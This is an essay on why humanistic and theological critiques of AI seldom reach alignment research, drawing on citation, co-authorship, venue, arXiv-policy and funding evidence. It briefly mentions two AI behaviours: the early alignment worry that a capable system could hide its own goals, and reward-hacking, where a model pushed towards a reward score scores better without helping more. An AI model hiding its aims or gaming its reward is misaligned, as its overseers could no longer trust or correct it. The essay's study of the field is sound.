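# Why humanistic and theological critiques of AI rarely reach technical alignment research

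## What are the two literatures, and what would it mean for one to reach the other?

Technical alignment research uses machine learning, mathematics or experiments to make AI systems act as their developers or users intend. Humanistic critiques of AI are objections to AI, or to its aims, from philosophy, literary studies, history and neighbouring fields. Theologians have raised parallel objections from within their religious traditions. The critics began writing several decades before alignment researchers did. Both groups write about what it takes to understand a sentence, how people come to want things and what good conduct looks like, but alignment papers seldom cite the critics.

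### What alignment researchers do

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, trace the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016 and to researchers who feared that a future system much cleverer than people would pursue its own goals and hide them. University and company researchers then adopted the phrase and broadened its meaning. Some now call a model aligned when it reliably does the task its developers or users set. Others ask whether a system, once in use, worsens prejudice or misinformation. The original worry about takeover also persists.

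These ideals can conflict. Training a model to invent fewer facts makes it more reliable and may reduce misinformation, but a researcher who fears an AI takeover may still object because the same training makes the system more competent without addressing its aims. Jha and colleagues also note that people who worry about social harm are often trying to fix the model together with the people and institutions around it. Much humanistic critique also targets this larger system, while most technical work is about the model alone.

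### How developers make a language model

Most of the current argument is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A developer starts with an enormous body of text, most of it by human writers, and a network of adjustable numbers. The network receives a passage and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the correct token slightly more likely, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Engineers call this stage pretraining.

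*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a pretrained model as a "document generator". It needs further training to become a chatbot. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He gave a pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organisations and plant breeders' rights, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

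Those later stages are called post-training. In the standard process, the developer first continues next-token prediction, but only on carefully written questions and answers, so that the model learns to answer. The developer then uses preference learning, which trains the model on choices by people or other models between pairs of answers. The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

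RLHF works through an intermediary. People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a second model whose job is to give any answer a score. The usual way of linking scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, the chance that a person prefers A is taken to be

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

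If two options have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73 per cent, and a lead of three raises it to about 95. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices people made. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both would change nothing. In the basic set-up, the data do not record why anyone chose as they did.

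Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Lambert acknowledges that the score is "at best a proxy objective", and a model pushed too hard towards it gets better at scoring without getting better at helping, often by writing longer answers. Direct preference optimisation, a variant from 2023, skips the separate reward model and learns from the pairs directly. Developers also reward models for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, and this takes up a growing share of training.

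Some developers also train their models towards a constitution, a written statement of values and conduct. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the early version of this method, in which people contributed only the principles and a model tuned to them supplied the rewards. Fortune (2026) reported that the model being trained also uses the document to criticise and revise its own answers. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Claude uses this document to write practice conversations and rank possible responses, and Anthropic can then train later models on the results.

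It is easy to picture a constitution as a set of orders that the model reads before it answers you. Developers can use one that way, but Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, puts more weight on creating and grading training data. Joe Carlsmith helped to write Claude's constitution, and thinks such a document may be better understood as a guide to raising the model than as a law for it to follow. (OpenAI's equivalent is called a "model spec", and Carlsmith does not think much hangs on the word.)

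Language models are trained on human writing, human judgements about which answer is better and, sometimes, an essay on good character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* proposes that a system that predicts text well has to simulate the people and characters who appear in it, and that post-training refines one of those characters, the Assistant. The company argues that it makes sense to discuss the Assistant's psychology as one discusses Hamlet's, a subject on which literary scholars might reasonably expect to have been consulted. It leaves open how much of a model's behaviour the theory explains.

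### Continental philosophy and theology

Continental philosophy is a loose name for a group of mainly French and German traditions. They include phenomenology (the close description of lived experience), hermeneutics (the theory of interpretation, including how a general text or rule applies to a particular case), psychoanalytic theory, and deconstruction (a way of reading that questions a text's unspoken assumptions). People usually define continental philosophy by contrast with analytic philosophy, which began with Bertrand Russell, G. E. Moore and Ludwig Wittgenstein. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphilosophy*, these three held that philosophy should start by analysing propositions.

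No one draws the border between analytic and continental philosophy well. *Analytic and Continental* (2005), a post on the widely read philosophy blog Leiter Reports, points out that philosophers are good at spotting clear cases, such as David Lewis on the analytic side and Jacques Lacan on the continental, but bad at naming any doctrine that separates them. The labels don't match either, since "analytic" refers to a method and "continental" to a place. *On Analytic vs. Continental Philosophy*, on The Brains Blog, gives a rough but more useful contrast, in which analytic philosophers take logic, mathematics and science as their main authorities, and continental philosophers take art and hermeneutics.

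To decide whether a language model believes that Paris is in France, an analytic philosopher will usually ask what conditions a state must meet to count as a belief, and then whether anything in the model meets them. Researchers can sometimes turn those conditions into an experiment. A phenomenologist is more likely to ask what sort of being has a world in which cities are places it could travel to or be homesick for, and to doubt that predicting text amounts to having such a world. It is much less clear what experiment would bear on that doubt.

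Alignment researchers use philosophy, and laboratories employ philosophers, but the philosophy is mostly analytic. Jha and colleagues note that much of the work on AI takeover assumes that preferences adequately describe what a system aims at, and that being rational is close to satisfying them as fully as possible. Analytic philosophers and economists have spent decades putting such ideas into mathematical form, so engineers can readily use them.

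Some continental claims about AI concern what machines lack, such as a body, a history or a stake in anything. Others concern what happens to people's judgement and desire when they hand much of both to a calculating system. A better model might refute claims about what machines lack, but it would do little to refute claims about the effect on users, and might make those claims more pressing.

Theology is reasoned inquiry into God, and into everything else in relation to God, usually from inside a religious tradition and answerable to its scriptures and teaching. Much Christian writing on AI centers on the statement in Genesis that God made human beings in the divine image, and theologians disagree about where that image lies. If it lies in reason or language, a machine with both is a serious challenge. If it lies in the capacity for relationship with God and other people, the machine's test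 scores are irrelevant. Others locate it in the task God gave humanity of caring for creation, and a few of them say a sufficiently advanced machine could share in that task. In each case, theologians consider what a person is before they consider what a machine can do.

A few thinkers come up repeatedly. Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), the German philosopher who wrote *Being and Time*, asked what it means for anything to be, and held that people know the world first by dealing with it and only then by describing it. Maurice Merleau-Ponty (1908–1961), a French phenomenologist, put the living body at the centre of perception. Hans-Georg Gadamer (1900–2002), the decisive figure in twentieth-century hermeneutics according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans-Georg Gadamer*, argued that every reader interprets from within a tradition. Jacques Lacan (1901–1981), a French psychoanalyst,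 taught that desire takes shape through language and through what we suppose other people want. René Girard (1923–2015), a French literary critic who made his career in the United States, proposed the theory of mimetic desire, which holds that people learn what to want by copying other people's desires.

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) argued from the 1960s onwards that human skill rests on bodily know-how that no set of rules captures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger* lists him among the philosophers influenced by *Being and Time*. Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* is an encyclical (a formal papal teaching letter) on protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026 and it appeared ten days later, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

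Only Dreyfus and Leo made AI itself a main subject. Later scholars have usually had to apply the others' ideas to AI, so an engineer who encounters Girard or Gadamer at all will probably do so second-hand.

### Four steps of reach

When people complain that one literature never reaches another, they can mean quite different things. An idea can be cited, discussed, tested or adopted in practice, and one of these can happen without the others.

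Suppose a scholar of the novel publishes an essay arguing that chatbots apologise badly because their "sorry" doesn't commit them to acting differently, as an apology does in fiction and in life. The scholar also argues that people who read thousands of these apologies will come to expect less of the word.

- Cited: a paper on chatbot tone lists the essay in its introduction, in a bracket with six other works on social concerns.
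- Discussed: another paper spends a page on the argument, asks whether it holds for a model that keeps no memory between conversations, and accepts about half of it.
- Tested: a research group collects conversations in which a model apologises for a mistake, counts how often the same mistake returns within a few turns, and compares this with conversations in which the model corrected itself without apologising.
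- Adopted: a developer tells the people who compare answers to mark down any apology that no correction follows, retrains the reward model on their choices, and releases a chatbot that says sorry less and fixes more.

The scholar's essay was about what happens to the word "sorry" among human beings, while the experimenters counted repeated mistakes. To operationalise a concept is to turn it into something that one can measure, train on or test, and doing so tends to leave out part of the original concern. People may disagree about whether the count is a fair stand-in for the scholar's point or misses it altogether, and more data will not necessarily settle the disagreement.

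An idea need not go through these steps in order. The developer might have heard the scholar give a talk, changed the instructions the following week and never written a paper, in which case no search of bibliographies would find the influence. Anthropic consulted outside experts while writing its constitution, and expects to consult more for later versions, in fields including theology and philosophy. Such advice can change a training document without being cited.

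A citation can mean very little. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* cites five works in a single bracket for the statement that RLHF has met wide criticism "on both technical and theoretical points". This is normal practice, and readers learn from it that the criticism exists, but it isn't evidence that the criticism changed how anyone trained a model.

Practice could also come to agree with the essay by coincidence. The developer might have changed the instructions because users were complaining about grovelling chatbots, even if the essay had reached nobody. Similar vocabulary is weak evidence of influence for the same reason. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* applies words like "virtue" and "wisdom" to a model, and both words have long histories in philosophy and theology. But the reason the company gives is partly about engineering, since a model that learned from human text will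 probably reason with human concepts by default. Showing influence requires further evidence, such as an acknowledgement, a joint author or a record of who talked to whom.

Three questions remain. The first is how large the gap is. Counts of citations and joint papers can partly answer this, though they are much better at detecting citation than adoption. The second is what causes the gap. Separate journals, careers, vocabularies and standards of proof may all contribute, but alignment researchers may also have looked at the critiques and had good reasons to set them aside. The third is whether the gap did any harm. It did only if a critic had a correct and usable idea that technical researchers didn't find on their own, and their work was worse without it. I can't usefully guess how often that happened, so each objection has to be examined separately.

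## How separate are they, by citation and co-authorship?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often alignment papers cite theologians or continental philosophers. Researchers have instead measured related gaps, mainly between AI safety and AI ethics, and between language technology and other academic fields. These are loose proxies. AI ethics researchers mostly work on problems like discrimination and privacy, and many publish at the same conferences as engineers, so a safety researcher could write papers with them for years without meeting a theologian or continental philosopher.

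Some of these studies count citations and others count joint papers. A joint paper is better evidence than a citation that two people engaged with each other's work. But co-authorship counts miss an engineer who reads Gadamer in their spare time, and they work poorly for scholars who mostly write alone.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), mapped collaboration at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security. They started with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and then used a language model to remove the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

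Each paper's score is the share of its keyword matches that are safety terms, so a paper with three safety matches and one ethics match scores 0.75. Papers that score 1 are "pure" safety, those that score 0 are "pure" ethics, and the rest are mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones.

The map of people includes the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, with a tie between any two who had written together. Homophily, the share of ties that stay inside one group, was 83.1 per cent. Sorting the same people into two groups by coin toss would keep about half of the ties inside a group.

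Roytburg and Miller describe these as ties between people who work exclusively on one side. That can't be quite right, because if someone who has written only pure safety papers wrote one with someone who has written only pure ethics papers, the joint paper would have to be both. The 17 per cent of ties that cross must therefore involve people who have done some of each, as 51 per cent of these repeat authors have by the study's own count. It is safer to read the 83 per cent as the share of ties between people who lean the same way. Some of that agreement is automatic, since an author's label comes from the same papers that create the ties.

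They also looked at bridging authors, the people who connect the two groups. Suppose Ana works on safety and Chloe on ethics, and they have never met, but both have written papers with Ben. The shortest path from Ana to Chloe has two steps and runs through Ben. Roytburg and Miller traced such paths between safety and ethics authors and asked how many ran through the best-connected people. The top 5 per cent of authors, about 228 people, carried 88.1 per cent of them. (The abstract gives this as 5 per cent of papers, but the results are for authors.)

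A few prolific people sit on many of the shortest paths in almost any collaboration network, so this number needs a comparison before it can show that the connection is unusually fragile. Roytburg and Miller built two comparisons. In the first, they kept every tie and assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. In the second, they kept each author's number of ties but randomised the collaborators.

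| Share of safety–ethics shortest paths that run through | Real network | Random labels | Random partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 1%, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

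With random labels there is no real border between safety and ethics, yet the top 5 per cent still carry 86.4 per cent of the paths. So nearly all of the concentration comes from how authors at these conferences collaborate in general. Roytburg and Miller emphasise the fall to zero after 100 authors are removed, and take it as a sign that exchange between the fields depends on a few individuals. That may be true, but this test doesn't show it, because the same fall happens in both artificial networks.

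Removing the 400 best-connected authors is a slightly more informative test. It raised homophily from 83.1 to 90.7 per cent, which suggests that these authors account for a disproportionate share of the links between the groups.

The figure I trust most is less dramatic, but it still shows that safety and ethics researchers are moderately further apart than they would be by chance. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are assigned at random.

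Social-science doctoral students have drawn a smaller map by hand, from 200 safety papers that practitioners treat as a canon. More than 95 per cent of its 1,815 authors belong to one connected network. People with several affiliations make up less than a tenth of the total but hold most of the central positions. The students considered adding citations but decided against it, arguing that it is hard to tell what a citation means or to weigh old citations fairly against new ones in such a fast-moving field. That choice is sensible for studying how safety researchers collaborate, but a map that starts from the field's own canon and leaves out citations cannot show an outsider's influence.

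### Where the two fields publish

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) compare what safety and ethics papers contain and where they appear. They used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences from their titles and abstracts. They counted a paper as a safety paper only if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. This definition is narrower than Roytburg and Miller's, which also includes robustness and explainability.

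Of the 2,182 safety papers, 97.1 per cent appeared at general machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and only 63 papers at the three conferences devoted to ethics. Ethics researchers are much less confined, with 65.8 per cent of their papers at the general conferences. So the two groups do share venues, mostly because ethics researchers go where the engineers are. (Why safety researchers seldom make the opposite trip has a lot to do with careers and funding.)

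AI safety and AI ethics share a conference, but their papers still use different language. Only 8.8 per cent of safety papers use the vocabulary of ethics in their abstracts, and 11.3 per cent mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8 per cent of ethics papers.

The study also comes closer than most to counting philosophical papers. It classes 313 of the 4,226 ethics papers, about 7 per cent, as mainly about "normative and philosophical foundations", and 37 safety papers as mainly about agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. Neither category separates analytic from continental philosophy. Because the model classified papers from their titles and abstracts alone, it would miss a page on Merleau-Ponty in the middle of a paper.

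If safety researchers are this far from colleagues who attend the same conferences, they are probably further from theologians, who mostly don't attend them. This is an inference, and these numbers don't measure how much further.

### What AI papers cite

Citation counts cover AI research more widely. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) sorted by field about 3.1 million citations from some 77,000 papers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Computer science received 81.8 per cent of them, linguistics 7.6, mathematics 2.8, psychology 2.6 and sociology 1.0. The last four were the most-cited fields outside computer science, so philosophy's share is presumably no higher than sociology's.

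Even one per cent of the 3.1 million citations would be 31,000, so philosophy could have a real presence in NLP. But field totals don't distinguish citations of Bertrand Russell from citations of Jacques Lacan.

The gap used to be narrower. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) tracked AI papers from 1950 onwards in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* and found that early researchers cited philosophy and art strongly, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. Wahle and colleagues found the same shift within NLP, where computer science's share of citations rose from about 54 per cent in 1990 to 83 per cent in 2020.

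In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) analysed 101,919 AI papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2014 and 2024. They inferred each author's discipline from earlier publications and trained a classifier to find sentences that express ethical or social concerns. The share of those sentences written by teams that included a social scientist or humanist, but no natural scientist or medical researcher, fell from 25.7 per cent in 2014 to 3.8 per cent in 2024. The share written by teams made up entirely of computer scientists rose from 49.0 to 71.2 per cent.

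That is a large change. Computer scientists still cared about social questions, but they increasingly wrote about them without social scientists or humanists as co-authors. This is compatible with their having learned from the humanities, worked things out for themselves, or missed a great deal. The study also puts social scientists and humanists in one category, so it counts a political scientist the same as a theologian, and the category probably includes far more political scientists.

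Some evidence suggests less separation. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that the mix of disciplines in AI citations has stayed largely the same over time. It also describes NLP's citations as concentrated in the humanities, but its examples are linguistics, cognitive neuroscience and experimental psychology. The apparent conflict with the evidence above therefore depends largely on what a database classifies as "humanities".

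Insularity is also common in academia. Wahle and colleagues found that the share of NLP citations going to other NLP papers rose from 5 per cent in 1980 to about 40 per cent by 2022, which was average for an academic field. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares NLP, machine learning and computer vision, which share many methods. Papers in each field cite their own community 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as expected by chance, and cite each of the other two less often than expected. Since computer vision researchers under-cite even NLP, it would be surprising if alignment researchers kept up with hermeneutics.

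One map of academic citations does label theology separately. In *Fragmentation of AI research*, an undated post for the analytics company Digital Science, Draux linked 172 fields by their citations from 2014 to 2023. Most fields, including AI and machine learning, fall in one dense mass. Theology and religious studies are at the end of an arm extending from it, and Draux describes the fields there as citing only each other. But the map includes only links that made up more than 10 per cent of a field's citations. AI papers could cite theologians thousands of times without changing the map, so it shows little more than that theology is not a major source for AI.

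### How alignment papers treat human values

It is hard to tell from bibliographies whether researchers discuss an idea without reading the papers themselves. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They started from four papers with more than 1,000 citations each, including the 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* and the 2022 paper behind OpenAI's instruction-following models. They then collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited any of the four, and kept those in which human values were a central subject.

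Two of the authors read each paper and checked whether it defined or described "value" and whether it specified whose values it meant. They also checked whether it treated values as principles or as preferences, which a researcher can infer from people's choices.

They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used preferences in place of values. Some form of utility maximisation, which means training a system to get the highest possible score on a single scale, appeared in 87 per cent. Only 9 per cent based values on principles, and 91 per cent did not name a particular group of people whose values the model should follow.

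The first of these results matters most for whether humanistic and theological critiques reach alignment research. Philosophers and anthropologists disagree at length about what values are, and a paper that gives no account of values leaves no place to address that disagreement. Whether preferences are a poor substitute for values is a separate question.

These numbers are tentative, partly because the seed papers are all connected with preference learning, so papers that cite them were always likely to use preferences. Smart and colleagues acknowledge something similar, saying that utility maximisation is inherent in RLHF and that the 87 per cent is not surprising. A sample that started from the mathematical theory of agents, or from interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), might look quite different. The sample also stops in 2024, so it excludes newer documents like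 Anthropic's 2026 constitution.

The readers are critics of the field who present the paper as a "critical intervention", and they had to make judgements that people can easily disagree about. They report that pairs of readers agreed about 85 per cent of the time overall, but the rates they list for fifteen questions average about 70 per cent.

Agreement was good on whether a paper treated values as preferences (85.5 per cent) and whether it used utility maximisation (84.2 per cent). It was 75.1 per cent on whether the paper defined values at all, so the 79 per cent figure is a little uncertain. Readers agreed only 52.8 per cent of the time on whether a paper's description of values was "thin" (treating a value as an abstract quantity to be weighed) or "thick" (placing it in the life of the people who hold it). They scored 0.07 on a standard scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement,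 so the finding that 66 per cent of papers were thin and 3 per cent thick should be given almost no weight.

This is awkward because the question about thin and thick is the most humanistic one in the set. The distinction, which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made famous, is entirely about interpretation. Five people who believed in it and had written the questions themselves could not apply it consistently. An engineer might conclude that the concept is too vague to use, while an anthropologist might reply that a form with three possible answers could not capture it.

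### A spot check of three reference lists

Without a direct count, one can still check reference lists for particular names. The lists in Smart and colleagues, Roytburg and Miller, and Silva include no works by Heidegger, Merleau-Ponty, Gadamer, Lacan, Girard, Dreyfus, Pope Leo XIV, Augustine or Aquinas.

Three reference lists are a tiny sample, and they come from papers about the field by people who want it to be more open, not from typical alignment papers. But that makes the absence of humanistic and theological critiques more interesting, since these researchers looked for ideas outside computer science and cited other ones.

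Smart and colleagues cite Geertz, the anthropologist David Graeber and the philosopher Sally Haslanger. Their closest citation to phenomenology is probably *The Blind Spot*, a 2024 book on why science cannot ignore human experience. Roytburg and Miller say that AI ethics draws on critical theory, citing a single article about Michel Foucault and technology.

Silva and Oduro's paper is the exception, because its whole argument comes from a humanistic critique. The Jamaican writer and theorist Sylvia Wynter holds that Western thought has passed off one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as the human being in general. Silva and Oduro turned this difficult idea from literary and cultural theory into three predictions about AI research that an engineer could check, and stated beforehand what results would count against them. One prediction was that researchers would describe racial harm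 as bias and not as a safety problem. Of 254 papers on race, 3 described the harm in safety terms. The test is imperfect because, under the study's own definitions, most work on social bias counts as ethics, though Silva and Oduro coded the vocabulary separately for that reason.

Technical researchers rarely engage with work from other disciplines, even on words they use freely. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*, examined papers at leading conferences that mention democracy or democratisation. About three-quarters mention it only once. In papers that refer to "democratising" AI, the term usually means making AI cheaper or easier to use. Most of these papers engage very little with work from other disciplines, although political theorists have long written about democracy. The same could easily be true of papers that use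 "virtue" or "wisdom", but nobody appears to have studied them.

### Citation in the other direction

Theologians cite people associated with alignment. *Co‑Intelligence and the Ethics of Alignment*, a paper for the November 2026 meeting of the American Academy of Religion, proposes to treat alignment as a moral and relational problem. According to its abstract, it draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, as well as the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas and theologians such as John Cobb. Theological journals have carried articles on the risks of superintelligence since at least 2021.

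Theologians who cite Bostrom or Russell are easy to find, while the reference lists above contain no theologians from the traditions in question. A handful of examples can't establish a rate, and the comparison slightly overstates theologians' engagement with technical work. Bostrom, Russell and Tegmark have all written popular books, and citing a popular book takes much less effort than following a paper on reward models.

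Scholars outside computer science may also be missing much of the technical work. Frank reports in *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications* that social scientists are less likely to cite AI research when its authors work in industry. Companies now do a great deal of alignment research. If theologians read in the same way, many will know Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) much better than they know how a laboratory trains a model today.

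## How do venues, funding and careers keep the two apart?

In late May 2023, researchers at Stanford University posted a paper on arXiv that introduced direct preference optimisation, the variant of preference learning without a reward model. About five months later, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, released Zephyr, a chatbot it had trained with the method. The researchers did not present the paper at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, until that December.

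Humanities articles circulate differently. *Computational scapegoats*, a 19-page article about Girard's idea of mimetic desire and the training of language models to copy human writing, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Subjectivity* in June 2025. It ends with speculation about people and machines learning side by side, which suits an essay but leaves an engineer with nothing to run. The Stanford paper, by contrast, contains a formula that a programmer can turn into about a dozen lines of code.

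The two also reach different readers. arXiv's mailings cover new papers, replacements and cross-listings from other subjects, according to its help page *Availability of submissions*. A machine-learning researcher can see a paper within days of its upload. The same researcher would come across the Girard article only by following *Subjectivity* or searching for Girard. This is largely true of *Zygon* and *Theology and Science* as well, where theologians publish much of their work on AI, and less so of *AI & Society*, which computer scientists also write for.

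Researchers in either field have little reason to write for the other. A well-known machine-learning paper can lead to an industry job, and OpenAI's median technical salary is about five times the average stipend of a computer science PhD student. Hiring committees in the humanities tend to reward books and single-author articles, so a literary scholar who spends a year on a conference paper with engineers may get little credit for it.

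Review at humanities journals commonly takes many months, so a laboratory may change how it trains its models before a critique of its method appears. This delay handicaps some critiques, but it does not keep engineers from reading older works such as *Being and Time*, which was published in 1927.

### Where alignment researchers publish

Many alignment researchers find even their own conferences too slow. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, as saying that the fastest conferences take about three months, a very long time at the frontier. Some researchers post their work first on LessWrong, a web forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum.

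To join the Alignment Forum, people must earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators don't consider a job in alignment enough. This requirement is hard for a theologian to meet, but it also applies to professors of machine learning.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has listed why safety researchers outside universities say they avoid academic venues. Some say that they already work with everyone they want to talk to, and others that they don't know how to write machine-learning papers. Transformer also reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. These researchers' neglect of humanistic thinkers such as Gadamer is part of a wider inattention to other fields, including closely related technical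 ones.

LessWrong accepts essays of any length, with or without data, from anyone who signs up, although moderators check newcomers' first posts. A literary scholar could write an objection in an evening and be debating it with alignment researchers the next day. Few seem to have tried, perhaps because a forum post doesn't help an academic career and regular users expect newcomers to know their vocabulary.

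Some critics blame company power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that a small group of industrialists appears to constrain what computer science publications can say. There is some support for this from a former OpenAI employee, who told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications. Such reviews could well discourage a researcher from writing about whether the company's aims make sense. But the general conferences publish most of the ethics papers that Silva and Oduro counted, so they are not closed to social criticism.

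### What arXiv's new rules mean for conceptual work

In October 2025, arXiv tightened its rules for review articles and position papers in computer science. The Decoder reported that these submissions must now include proof that a journal or conference has accepted them after peer review. arXiv said it was responding to a flood of such papers, many of them written with AI.

An engineer would probably class most humanistic critiques as position papers, which argue for a view. A researcher can still post an experiment on reward models at once, but a critic who thinks the experiment rests on a confused idea of preference may have to get through peer review before posting a response, and by then the discussion may have moved on.

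The rule is less strict than it sounds, though. arXiv had never officially accepted these kinds of paper, and its moderators had let them in at their discretion. Research on the social effects of technology is exempt. An article that a peer-reviewed journal has accepted, like *Computational scapegoats*, also meets the condition, so the main drawback for a humanities scholar is delay.

Philosophers closer to the field face the same uncertainty. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, and argue that this view is in tension with how people in the field think and talk. The paper reached arXiv in May 2025, five months before the rule. It contains an argument and no experiment, and it isn't obvious whether a moderator would now treat it as research or as a position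 paper.

A January 2026 change to arXiv's submission rules probably matters more to newcomers. Until then, a first-time author needed only an email address from a reputable institution. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that first-time authors now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field. arXiv has no section for theology or literary studies, so scholars in those fields would have to find an endorser in a neighbouring field or a co-author who already posts on arXiv.

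arXiv's October 2026 cap of two papers a month per submitter matters much less, because very few scholars who write alone finish that many. Boboris (2026) announced the cap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* as a "stopgap" while arXiv works out how to handle AI-assisted writing. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Rejected papers count towards the limit (theHigherGeometer, 2026), but papers that a co-author uploads do not. The blogger telescoper (2026) therefore expects large collaborations to take turns uploading, which scholars who write alone can't do.

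The volume of submissions is a bigger problem for humanistic and theological critics. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the author cap. Readers have to skip most of them, and an essay by an unknown author from an unfamiliar discipline is easy to skip.

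### How the field recruits

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how AI safety became a community. They analysed online community-building (web forums and career advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" argues that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The community's members drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future; and the study of risks to humanity's existence.

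The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. The student then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers posted by other members in the evenings. The student never needs to meet anyone from a humanities department, unless the campus group happens to include one.

Philanthropists paid for much of the AI safety community's growth. In 2022 the Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave grants to many organisations and people in the community. The fund dissolved when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt, but the community carried on. Shazeda Ahmed said in an interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that her team started with the Future Fund when asking who does AI safety work. The people it found had mostly studied computer science,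 engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from physics and philosophy.

Ahmed is a critic of this community and describes the public release of ChatGPT as a marketing stunt. Starting from one donor's grants would also tend to turn up people who knew each other. The larger limitation is that the study deliberately excludes parallel communities. Phenomenologists also have a canon, summer schools and patrons, and without a comparison it's hard to say whether AI safety is unusually closed or just a young academic field with wealthy funders.

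The field has also changed since 2022. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and that university computer science departments now take the subject seriously. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, describes AI safety as a "space between fields" where universities, companies, non-profits and governments trade with one another. Its map of joint papers shows that people with hybrid credentials connect academia and industry. The paper describes a more open field than Ahmed does, but its abstract mentions no comparable link to the humanities.

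### Who pays for what

Scholars of religion have funding for work on AI. The University of Notre Dame's *Notre Dame Ethics Initiative 2025 Year-End Update* (2025) records a $50.8 million grant in December 2025 from the Lilly Endowment, a private foundation that supports religious, educational and community work. An earlier planning grant of $539,000 paid for 200 focus groups and interviews.

Lilly gave a single Catholic university more than the total of the Alignment Project, an international fund that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts that total at £27 million (roughly $36 million), including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight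 in one year, about a quarter of what Lilly gave the university.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has spent far more on AI more broadly, giving over $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI". The totals therefore depend heavily on what one counts. But lack of funds is a poor explanation for theologians' absence from alignment papers, at least since late 2025.

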